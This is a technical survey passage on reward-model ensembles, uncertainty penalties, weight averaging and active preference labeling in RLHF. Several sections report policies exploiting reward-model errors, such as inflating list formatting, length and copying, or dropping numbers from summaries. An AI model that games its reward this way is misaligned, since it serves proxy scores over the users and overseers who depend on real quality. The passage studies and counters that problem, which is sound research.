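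A single larger reward model can match or beat an ensemble of smaller ones. On summaries, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total) won 85.0% of the time, and one 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3%. On the assistant task, the ensemble was ahead, 79.2% to 77.9%. Five 220-million-parameter models did worse than one 770-million-parameter model on both tasks, despite having more parameters in total. When both options are available, it is therefore worth testing both. An ensemble makes most sense once the largest pretrained model that the budget allows is already in use.

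Because the judge model was trained on the same labels as the ensemble members, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose model, to compare responses. In these comparisons, best-of-n was again significantly worse with single 3-billion-parameter reward models than with ensembles on both tasks. The advantage of pretrain over fine-tune ensembles was significant for summaries but not for the assistant task.

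### Exploits that every member rewarded

Exploits remained even when win rates rose. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked simple statistics of the responses during reinforcement learning with pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models. About 8% of the answers in the assistant labels were lists, and the share was about the same for preferred and rejected answers. By the end of training, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The same happened with policies trained against three of the five ensemble members individually.

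In the Reddit task, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. The labels showed a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, which training amplified far beyond anything in the data. In the news task, in contrast, the summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. Ensembles gave only small improvements there, probably because all the members rewarded this strategy.

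The researchers give a plausible reason why the members agreed about these responses. Ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy far from that boundary, into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

### Using an ensemble with a KL penalty

An ensemble can reduce the reward model's errors, while a KL penalty limits the harm they cause. The harm from an overrated response grows with exp(error/λ), where λ is the KL weight, so halving the error allows half the KL weight for the same harm. A smaller λ lets the policy move further toward responses that really are better.

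Coste and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. On noisy labels, a single 44-million-parameter reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and the policy then performed considerably worse. With the minimum or the variance penalty, a weight of 0.01 was enough and reduced performance by almost nothing. Without any KL penalty, those two rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. In one run of 10,000 steps with λ = 0.01, the ensembles' gold reward remained close to its best level.

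Eisenstein and colleagues got less favorable results. The table shows the reward from their T5-XXL judge on the assistant task. The reward models have 220 million parameters each, and the ensembles average their members' scores. They trained every policy for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence.

| KL weight λ | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
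| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The best λ fell from 0.1 for a single model to 0.05 for a pretrain ensemble, a factor of 2 compared with 20 in Coste's experiments. The best reward rose from 1.43 to 1.75. At λ = 0.025, even the pretrain ensemble was past its peak. At 0.2 or above, the ensembles made almost no difference, because the penalty kept the policy to responses that a single model could already score accurately. A developer therefore gains little from an ensemble without also lowering λ.

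With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the single model reached its highest reward, 2.32, at λ = 0.025. The pretrain ensemble's reward kept rising as λ fell, reaching 2.65 at 0.01, the smallest value tested. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the T5-XXL judge probably shares some of the ensemble members' errors. When PaLM 2 was the judge, reinforcement learning showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew.

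### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a theorem in 2026 that helps explain these results. A training procedure can produce a different reward model for each seed, and r* is the average score that all these possible models would give a response. An ensemble's members are independent draws from these models. As the number of members k grows, the gold reward of the best policy for the ensemble's mean approaches that of the best policy for r*. The expected gap shrinks as 1/√k, so going from 5 members to 20 would halve it.

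If r* equals the gold reward, a large enough ensemble is as good as the gold reward. But if every possible member tends to make the same error, r* contains that error, and adding members only brings the policy closer to the one that exploits it.

The three-answer example from the discussion of KL penalties shows how sharp the difference can be. Suppose each of five ensemble members scores the bad answer either correctly at −3 or wrongly at 3, and the developer uses the mean with λ = 0.25.

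| Members that overrate the bad answer | Mean score for it | How often the best policy gives it | Average gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.05% | 0.97 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.8 | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| 5 of 5 | 3.0 | 87.9% | −2.52 |

Even a plain mean of the scores protects well when most members are wrong, as long as some are right. With the minimum, one correct member would be enough, but neither rule helps when all five are wrong.

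The theorem does not establish how many ensemble members a developer needs. The 1/√k is multiplied by a constant that, in the worst case for rewards between −3 and 3, could be as high as about 400 at λ = 1 and 100 billion at λ = 0.25. The proof also assumes a perfect optimizer, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test the theorem with real ensembles.

Still, it suggests why Coste and colleagues were so much more optimistic than Eisenstein and colleagues. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random. Because random flips don't teach a consistent wrong preference, they mainly make each reward model less stable, and averaging removes that instability. But human labels contain consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every reward model can learn and exaggerate.

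Coste's design also could not have revealed such habits. The gold model that created the labels also scored the policies, so if it overrated lists, a policy that wrote only lists would have counted as a success. Training length may also have contributed, since Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, while most of Coste's runs stopped after 3,000 steps. No one has separated these explanations by training both kinds of ensemble on both kinds of labels with the same judge. Until someone does, the results on human labels are the better guide for developers who use human labels.

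### How much the members' errors overlap

Afrin and Shihab put the theorem's distinction into a formula that a developer can estimate. If each of k members has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then the variance of the mean's error is

σ² · (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k).

An ensemble of k members with correlation ρ is therefore equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent members. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and adding more members cannot raise that number above 1/ρ = 2.

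In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four automated judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. That figure of 1.5 may be somewhat too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and they show that any noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by all four. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for language models used as judges. Nine models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes when they classified how pairs of sentences relate.

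The same algebra shows why disagreement is an unreliable sign of error. The expected variance among the members' scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k, which falls as the correlation ρ rises. For five members with σ² = 1, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces this variance from 0.64 to 0.16 but increases the variance of the mean's error from 0.36 to 0.84. Low disagreement can therefore mean either that the members are accurate or that they make similar errors.

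No calculation on the members' scores can distinguish an error they all share from a correct judgment. If every member overrates answers with lists by one point, the scores are the same as if those answers really were one point better. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a person's judgment or an answer key.

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles for selecting answers. They had a 360-million-parameter model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, then used the judges' combined score to pick one answer per problem. Compared with single judges, the mean of five judges reduced the inflation of the winning score by 0.107 on the judges' common scale and raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, to 10.0%. None of the other five selection rules was reliably better. The model solved only about 3% of the problems, so there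 were few correct answers to find. The result agrees with Eisenstein's finding that the plain mean is hard to beat, and it shows that a large drop in score inflation may bring only a small gain in quality.

### Where shared errors come from

A reward model's scores depend partly on the pretrained model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten public reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. More generally, the Llama models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma models gave higher scores to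 words about relationships. The probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to such words already showed this difference.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on both families with the same data and settings. The bias appeared again and was hard to train away. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model, whatever labels they were trained on. Five ensemble members built on the same base model would share these biases, so their disagreement would not reveal them.

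Ensemble members built on different base models may still learn the same bias from the labels they share. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how much models favored one opening phrase over another when the rest of the response was the same. The base models had different patterns of bias before training on preferences, but similar ones afterwards.

These results support building ensemble members on different model families, which also takes far less compute than pretraining five models from scratch. Llama and Gemma probably differ more than Eisenstein's five T5 models, which shared an architecture and were pretrained on text from the same collection. It is reasonable to guess that this would benefit RLHF, but the benefit has not been measured. Afrin and Shihab could not compare same-family with mixed-family ensembles, because both of their two-member ensembles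 came from a single family.

### Tests on larger reward models

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested ensembles of five 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025). They used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy and had GPT-4o-mini compare its responses with GPT-4o's. Before PPO training, the policy won 14.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward | Step at which the win rate peaked | Peak win rate |
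| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 896 | 47.8% |

The ensembles delayed the peak by 40% but hardly changed its height. They made the stopping point less critical, but a developer who used a single reward model and stopped at the right time would have done at most about a percentage point worse than with an ensemble. The researchers report no error bars, so even that difference may be noise. They were also promoting a rival method and took κ = 0.5 from the earlier work instead of tuning it, so a well-tuned ensemble might have done better.

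The experiment also shows that calculating a label saving from accuracy can be misleading. On the first version of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the mean of the five scored 84.8%, against 82.9% for a single model. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured, a single model would need more than three times as many labels to match that gain. But the mean's peak win rate was lower than the single model's, so by that measure the ensemble saved no labels.

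Sun and colleagues also checked whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar material. They compared ordinary chat with mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, and found that the ensemble's members disagreed about equally on all of them. If disagreement does not rise when the subject or even the language changes, penalizing it will do little to keep a policy from producing unfamiliar material.

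Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that disagreement between reward models helps identify poor responses only in extreme cases. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On the reference policy's responses, the difference between the two models' scores was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05). On responses from a policy trained to make the two models disagree, the correlation was −0.70. Since the researchers had searched for those responses, −0.70 is close to a best case for using disagreement this way.

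Early in training, a penalty on disagreement may therefore mostly add noise to the reward. A developer could avoid this by penalizing disagreement only when it is unusually high compared with disagreement on the reference policy's responses. This idea follows from the two correlations, but Bukharin and colleagues did not test it as a reward for training a policy.

### Checking an ensemble before relying on it

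For most developers, the plain mean of four or five members is a sensible starting point. It has no κ to tune, the arbitrary constants don't affect it, and it did as well as the alternatives in most of the tests on human labels. The minimum or a variance penalty is worth trying when the labels are very noisy or the members are small, because those rules did better under those conditions. Either way, the developer should rescale the combined score to a variance of 1 before searching for a new λ, because averaging narrows the spread of the scores.

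An ensemble should be compared with a single reward model whose run is stopped when its gold reward peaks. If the ensemble's gold reward peaks later but no higher, the ensemble has saved no labels. If the peak is higher, a judge from a different model family or human comparisons near the peak can show whether the gain is real.

The developer can catch exploits like the lists without new labels by tracking length, list formatting, copying and similar features during training and comparing them with the labeled responses. If a feature moves far outside its range in those responses, as when the share of lists rose from 8% to 50%, the policy has reached responses the labels barely cover. A few dozen human comparisons between answers with similar content, one written as a list and the other as prose, can then show whether people like the change. Adding those comparisons to the training data would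 correct all the members at once, which a sixth member could not do.

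## Cheaper estimates of reward uncertainty

At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reward model needs about 14 GB of memory, so an ensemble of five needs about 70 GB on top of the policy and its reference. All five must also score every response, so a long training run with 300,000 samples requires 1.5 million scorings. The same resources could instead support one larger reward model, which was sometimes just as good in tests by Eisenstein and colleagues. Several methods need less memory and computation because they keep a single large model and estimate its uncertainty from small additions to it.

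### Several heads on one model

A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer, the head, turns the features into a score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three heads and used the lowest of the three scores. Each extra head adds only about 2,000 weights, and a single pass through the model produces all the scores.

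They compared this with ordinary PPO and with a full ensemble of three separate models, using a policy of the same size and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell over 15 epochs of PPO. The three-headed model largely prevented the fall, and its gold reward stayed close to the full ensemble's. The full ensemble required training three models for three epochs each, while the three-headed model needed only one epoch, so it took roughly a ninth of the compute to train. But Coste's gains leveled off at four or five members, so a larger full ensemble might have done better.

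Heads that share a model may agree too much. If the shared features are frozen, every head solves the same convex fitting problem, so they all give nearly the same scores to responses like the labeled ones. They keep their random differences only along features that the labels hardly cover. Ahmed's group trained the shared model too, which allows the heads to differ more, but they still use the same features. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to the reward model's errors on summaries. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their open-ended questions left more room for uncertainty.

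### Ensembles of small adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has 1.6% as many weights. Several such corrections, called adapters, can share one frozen model. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses five adapters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and trains 1.25% of the parameters in total. Sharing the model saves memory but not scoring time, because each adapter still needs its own pass.

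Plain adapters were too similar. Their disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence, and after that it hardly distinguished good responses from those of overoptimized policies. The remedy was to stack the adapters' matrices and add a loss term that favors a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the stacked matrix's overall size. For two adapters with one row each, both of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. With this term, disagreement rose more gradually as KL divergence grew.

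The cleanest test used summaries, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a 350-million-parameter reward model, a 6-billion-parameter gold model and four seeds. Training on the mean of the diverse adapters still led to clear overoptimization. Subtracting the adapters' standard deviation removed the decline in gold reward, although the proxy reward ended lower. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may also discourage good but unusual responses.

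### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights into one. The runs differed in learning rate, dropout, data order and the checkpoint they started from. Averaging works because the weights of runs that share their pretraining stay close enough for the averaged model to be at least as accurate as the individual models. Scoring then takes no more compute than with a single model, though the developer still has to do every fine-tuning run.

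A simplified model shows how averaging the weights of reward models differs from averaging their scores. Suppose each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores multiplies the feature's contribution by p, but averaging the weights multiplies it by p², because both the part that detects the feature and the part that uses it shrink by p. With averaged weights, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore keeps 81% of its contribution, while one that 20% learn keeps only 4%. Consistent with this, when a quarter of the training labels were flipped, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the false labels than an ensemble did.

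In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Averaging six runs instead of two raised the peak of the control reward, which came from a larger reward model. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. The best KL weight λ was also lower than for a single model, as Eisenstein's group had found for ensembles. However, the AI model that judged the comparisons had also generated the training labels, and the ordinary ensemble in these tests had only two members because of computing limits.

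Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) reported less favorable results for weight averaging in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They compared their own reward model with weight averaging and with the mean of an ordinary ensemble, on four language models and four sets of prompts. In all sixteen combinations, their model beat weight averaging by a wider margin than it beat the ensemble. This is only an indirect comparison of weight averaging with the ensemble, but it is a reason not to assume that averaged weights match a full ensemble on other tasks.

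Averaging also leaves only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize or to use when choosing what people should label.

### Distance from the labeled responses

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from the features of an existing reward model, without training anything new. Write e for a response's features. Adding up e eᵀ over all the labeled responses, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, gives a matrix M that records which directions the labels cover. The uncertainty of a new response is

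U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b sets how cautious the estimate is.

Suppose the only two features are list formatting and legal jargon. The labels cover 100 responses with features (1, 0) and one with (0, 1), and the identity matrix is added with weight 1, so M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. With b = 1, a list gets an uncertainty of √(1/101) ≈ 0.10 and a response in jargon gets √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. A response with three times as much jargon as any labeled one gets 2.12. The developer computes M⁻¹ once, and each response needs one multiplication by it, which takes negligible compute compared with running the reward model.

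In a test with 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the uncertainty estimate U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are about the size of one 7-billion-parameter model, tracked the gap less well, and on summaries it did not rise steadily. Using five small models did not improve the tracking.

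Their training method, AdvPO, applies the estimate to the policy's average features instead of to each response. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses. The worst head within the confidence region lowers the average reward by b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g), and AdvPO trains the policy against that head. This is less pessimistic than penalizing every response separately, because unusual features in opposite directions cancel out in the average. AdvPO kept the gold reward high at small KL distances where it declined under ordinary PPO.

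They also trained on human labels and judged the results with GPT-4 and human help. Against PPO, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons and lost 20% on assistant prompts, and won 75% and lost 18% on summaries. Much of the gain on summaries probably came from the high-quality reference responses. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full version by 74% to 17%, about as badly as PPO did. Comparing PPO with the simpler method, which subtracts U from each response's score, is the fairer measure of what the uncertainty estimate itself contributes. The simpler method also beat PPO, by 33.5% to 27% on assistant prompts and 50% to 30% on summaries.

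### Replacing the score with a distribution

Each of these methods needs a rule for turning uncertainty into a lower reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one by treating a response's reward as a probability distribution p(r). An adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays λ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

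r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + λ · KL(Q‖p) }.

The solution has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sign reversed. The adversary multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/λ) and divides by C = E_p[exp(−r/λ)], so that the probabilities add up to 1. Its KL divergence from p is then −E_Q[r]/λ − log C. Multiplying by λ and adding E_Q[r] cancels the reward terms and leaves

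r̃ = −λ log E_p[exp(−r/λ)].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²)), and so

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2λ).

This is the variance penalty with κ = 1/(2λ). With σ = 0.5, it subtracts 0.125 from the reward at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 0.25. The effect on the policy grows faster as λ falls, because the best policy's probabilities depend on r̃/λ. Relative to a response with no uncertainty, the uncertain response becomes 1.13 times less likely at λ = 1 and 7.4 times less likely at λ = 0.25.

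The other ensemble rules are limits of the general formula, since r̃ approaches the members' mean as λ grows and their minimum as λ shrinks toward zero. The next table applies the formula to the disputed answer from the discussion of ensembles, which four members scored 4 and one scored −1, giving a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.

| KL weight λ | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2λ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
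| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

The exact formula cannot give a reward below the lowest score from any member, but at λ = 0.25 the variance formula gives one far below it, which the five scores cannot justify.

The minus sign in the derivation comes from the decision to guard against the worst case, so the derivation does not prove that uncertainty should lower the reward. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian argument without an adversary leads to μ + σ²/(2λ), which favors uncertain responses. The derivation also simplifies by using the same λ for the adversary and the policy, and the paper has no experiments.

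The reward distribution can come from an ensemble, a probabilistic head, or a reward model trained to output a distribution, as in the method Sun and colleagues proposed in 2025. Hahami's group also lists methods that optimize a low quantile of the reward distribution, fine-tune the reward model to be pessimistic, or send uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge.

### Setting κ

Unlike a κ copied from another experiment, κ = 1/(2λ) adjusts automatically when the developer rescales the rewards and λ together. But the λ of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues gives κ = 50, at least 100 times the values of 0.1 and 0.5 used in earlier experiments. A variance estimated from five ensemble members has a typical error of about 71%, and a κ this large would amplify that error and make the reward very noisy.

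The value 1/(2λ) therefore works better as an upper end of the search for κ than as a default. With rewards scaled to a variance of 1, a developer could start κ near 0.1 or 0.5, raise it by factors of three, and never let the penalized score fall below the lowest ensemble member's. Because κ and λ both restrain the policy, the developer needs to try each κ with at least two or three values of λ and compare the results by peak gold reward.

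The formula applies only to penalties on the variance. Zhai's penalty uses the standard deviation, and Zhang's U is in the same units, so κ has no units in either. For a normal distribution, subtracting one standard deviation from the average reward gives roughly the 16th percentile.

### Compressing the features

InfoRM, a reward model from Miao's group, compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers, with some random noise added, and predicts the reward from them. A second term in the loss penalizes the information these numbers carry about the response, so training favors keeping what helps predict the labels and dropping the rest. This is called an information bottleneck.

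Responses that GPT-4 marked as repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic lay far from the reference policy's responses in this compressed space. The researchers measure this with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where s is the compressed response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's responses. If these follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 and exceeds 168 only 1% of the time. The detector flags responses beyond that cutoff. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and rose sharply when outliers appeared. On a 7-billion-parameter model, stopping an ordinary run at that signal gave better results than a KL penalty, and it needed no new labels.

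The distance can also be used as a penalty, and a weight of 0.1 worked best. The next table shows how often InfoRM's policies won and lost against policies trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Helpfulness, no distance penalty | Helpfulness, with penalty | Harmlessness, no distance penalty | Harmlessness, with penalty |
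| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% – 9.9% | 66.3% – 9.6% | 34.9% – 28.4% | 42.8% – 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% – 9.1% | 76.1% – 8.8% | 37.6% – 32.9% | 45.2% – 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% – 14.7% | 64.8% – 11.3% | 29.7% – 37.8% | 33.9% – 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% – 12.1% | 71.2% – 6.9% | 25.1% – 27.3% | 42.1% – 18.8% |

Most of the gain in helpfulness comes from the compressed model. On harmlessness, that model lost to the KL penalty for two of the four models until the researchers added the distance penalty. They had no gold model, so they relied on win rates judged by GPT-4 over the course of training. These fell late in the run for the standard reward model but stayed stable for InfoRM with the distance penalty.

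Miao and colleagues also report that outliers in a standard reward model's features did not reliably correspond to bad responses. This is a possible problem for Zhang's method, which measures distance in such features. However, Miao's evidence is a two-dimensional plot, whereas Zhang's group compared U with the actual gap between proxy and gold rewards. Nobody has run both estimates on the same policy.

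### Low uncertainty about shared errors

All these estimates rest on one pretrained model, and they can be lowest where the policy exploits an error that every head or adapter makes. In the example with two features, the uncertainty of a list is 0.10 because the labels contain many lists, and it stays at 0.10 even if the reward model overrates every list by a full point. When the share of lists rose from 8% to 50% in Eisenstein's experiments, the estimated uncertainty of each list would have stayed the same. AdvPO's penalty on the average would have changed, but only by 0.42 × 0.10 ≈ 0.04.

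Weight averaging has the same limit, since a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight. An information bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the labels, including a slight preference for lists. The bottleneck's detector did well on repetition and needless refusals, but these are far from what the reference policy usually writes, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would catch a habit the policy already has.

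Zhang's and Coste's gold models also supplied the labels, and Ahmed's gold model came from the same model family as the proxies, so their gold-reward curves could easily have failed to show this problem. Zhang's and Miao's groups also ran experiments on human labels, which are more informative, but they reported only which policy won and didn't identify the remaining errors.

A developer can test an uncertainty estimate with a few dozen human judgments. They collect high-scoring responses that people dislike, from the late stage of an earlier run, and equally high-scoring responses that people like. If the disliked response has the higher uncertainty in only about half of all disliked-liked pairs, penalizing uncertainty will not help. A second reward model from a different family, with its own low-compute uncertainty estimate, would then be a better use of memory than more heads or adapters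 on the first.

The experiments kept the number of labels fixed, so they measure protection against overoptimization and not a label saving.

| Method | Cost beyond one reward model | Tuning needed | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five full models | Five times the training, memory and scoring | κ, or none for the mean | Later gold peak, sometimes a higher one |
| Three heads (Ahmed and colleagues) | Almost none | Number of heads | Gold curve close to that of three full models |
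| Five adapters (Zhai and colleagues) | About 1% more weights at 7 billion parameters, five scoring passes | κ and the diversity term | No decline in gold reward on summaries |
| Averaged weights (Ramé and colleagues) | Several training runs, no extra scoring | Which runs to average | 79.4% wins over a single model, higher and later peak |
| Last-layer features (Zhang and colleagues) | One matrix multiplication per response | b, and reference responses for AdvPO | Gold reward held up, 31–20 and 75–18 against PPO |
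| Effective reward (Hahami and colleagues) | The cost of estimating the distribution | None if κ = 1/(2λ) | No experiments |
| Information bottleneck (Miao and colleagues) | A small extra layer | Compression and distance weights | Beat a KL-penalized standard model on all four language models |

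## Choosing which comparisons to send to people

A developer who can afford more labels can use uncertainty estimates to choose which comparisons to have people label. The reward model should learn more from a comparison whose result it can't yet predict than from one whose result it can. Researchers call this approach active learning, and they call the formula that picks the comparisons an acquisition rule.

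### The querying loop

Most systems repeat five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Generate several candidate responses to each prompt.
3. Score the possible pairs with an acquisition rule and keep the best.
4. Buy labels for those pairs.
5. Retrain the reward model, and often the policy, then start again.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses batches of 64 prompts. The current 9-billion-parameter policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the rule picks one of the 120 possible pairs. Each batch therefore involves scoring 7,680 pairs but collecting only 64 labels, which in these experiments came from a larger reward model instead of people.

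### Close calls and disagreement

The simplest rule picks the least-confident pairs, those with a predicted preference probability closest to 0.5. It needs only one reward model, but a single model's prediction near 0.5 may reflect either a lack of data or real disagreement among people.

An ensemble can help distinguish the two. Here five members predict how likely the first response is to win:

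| | Members' probabilities | Mean | Variance | Expected information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 nats |
| Pair B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 nats |

The least-confident rule treats the pairs as equal, while a rule that picks the pair with the greatest variance chooses B. Suppose the labeler prefers the first response. For pair B, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the member that predicted 0.9 from 20% to 36% and lowers the weight of the member that predicted 0.1 from 20% to 4%. The ensemble's prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.7. For pair A, neither answer favors one member over another, so the label leaves the weights and the prediction unchanged.

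The last column measures this effect directly. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, use the formula

information = H(mean of the pᵢ) − mean of the H(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is member i's probability and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the label is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. Subtracting the average uncertainty within each member leaves the part that comes from their disagreement.

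Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, took nearly the opposite approach and picked the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. They trained with DPO, where the size of an update depends on the probability the model gave to the losing response winning. If the predicted gap is 3 points, the update has a weight of 0.95 when the favored response loses and 0.05 when it wins. A predicted tie gives a weight of 0.5 either way. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the 3-point pair would have an average weight of only 0.09, so the rule makes sense only for a model whose confident predictions are often wrong. Muldrew and colleagues found many such errors among the selected pairs. Their models had about 0.8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 supplied the labels.

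*CoAct* (2026) describes Muldrew and colleagues' rule as selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty, but they selected those with the highest. Results reported as "preference certainty" may therefore come from either rule.

### Accurate rewards or the best response

A rule can make the reward model more accurate without helping it find better responses. Suppose five members score four answers to a prompt:

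| | Members' scores |
| --- | --- |
| Good answer 1 | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Good answer 2 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Poor answer 1 | −3, 0, −3, 0, −3 |
| Poor answer 2 | 0, −3, 0, −3, 0 |

Every member of the ensemble ranks both good answers above both poor ones. The variance of the members' predicted probabilities is 0.05 for the pair of good answers and 0.20 for the pair of poor ones, so the greatest-disagreement rule would select the poor pair for people to compare. Their judgment would improve the reward model but would be little help to a policy that should give neither answer.

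Double Thompson sampling avoids this waste. It draws one ensemble member at random and picks the response that member scores highest, then draws again and does the same. If both draws give the same response, it repeats the second draw. In the example, members 1, 3 and 5 score good answer 1 highest and the others score good answer 2 highest, so people compare the two good answers.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested both rules with 100 candidates per prompt, a ten-member ensemble and a simulated labeler. The greatest-disagreement rule did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The paper suggests that the greatest-disagreement rule kept refining its estimates of responses already known to be poor.

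Three of the same researchers nevertheless worked on the 2026 system, which chooses the comparisons with the greatest disagreement. One possible reason for this choice is that the system's candidates come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer of them are poor. In the 2024 experiments, a fixed language model wrote all the candidates.

Finding the best response may not produce the best training data either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew candidates from 30 open models and used an AI judge as the labeler. Double Thompson sampling found strong responses, but pairs of strong responses gave DPO little to learn from. The researchers therefore designed two rules for choosing pairs with large differences in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs one draw's best response with another draw's worst. DeltaUCB raises one response's average score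 by a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation and lowers the other's in the same way, then picks the pair in which the adjusted scores give the first response the highest probability of winning.

In the four-answer example, double reversed Thompson sampling would pair a good answer with a poor one. Every ensemble member already gives the good answer at least an 88% chance of winning, so by the ensemble's estimate the label carries little information. Yet training on the data DeltaUCB selected produced a better policy and a better reward model than training on data selected for greatest disagreement. The researchers' explanation is that large differences in quality make the labels less noisy. This result is a reason not to treat an ensemble's estimate of information as a measure of a label's value for training.

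### Information about the parameters

Other rules come from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements. They are easiest to apply when a reward model has fixed features and its head computes a weighted sum of them. Let v be the difference between two responses' features, and p the predicted probability that the first response wins. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey, a label on that pair adds

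p(1 − p) v vᵀ

to a matrix that records how much the labels reveal about each weight. D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that make the determinant of this matrix as large as possible, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie.

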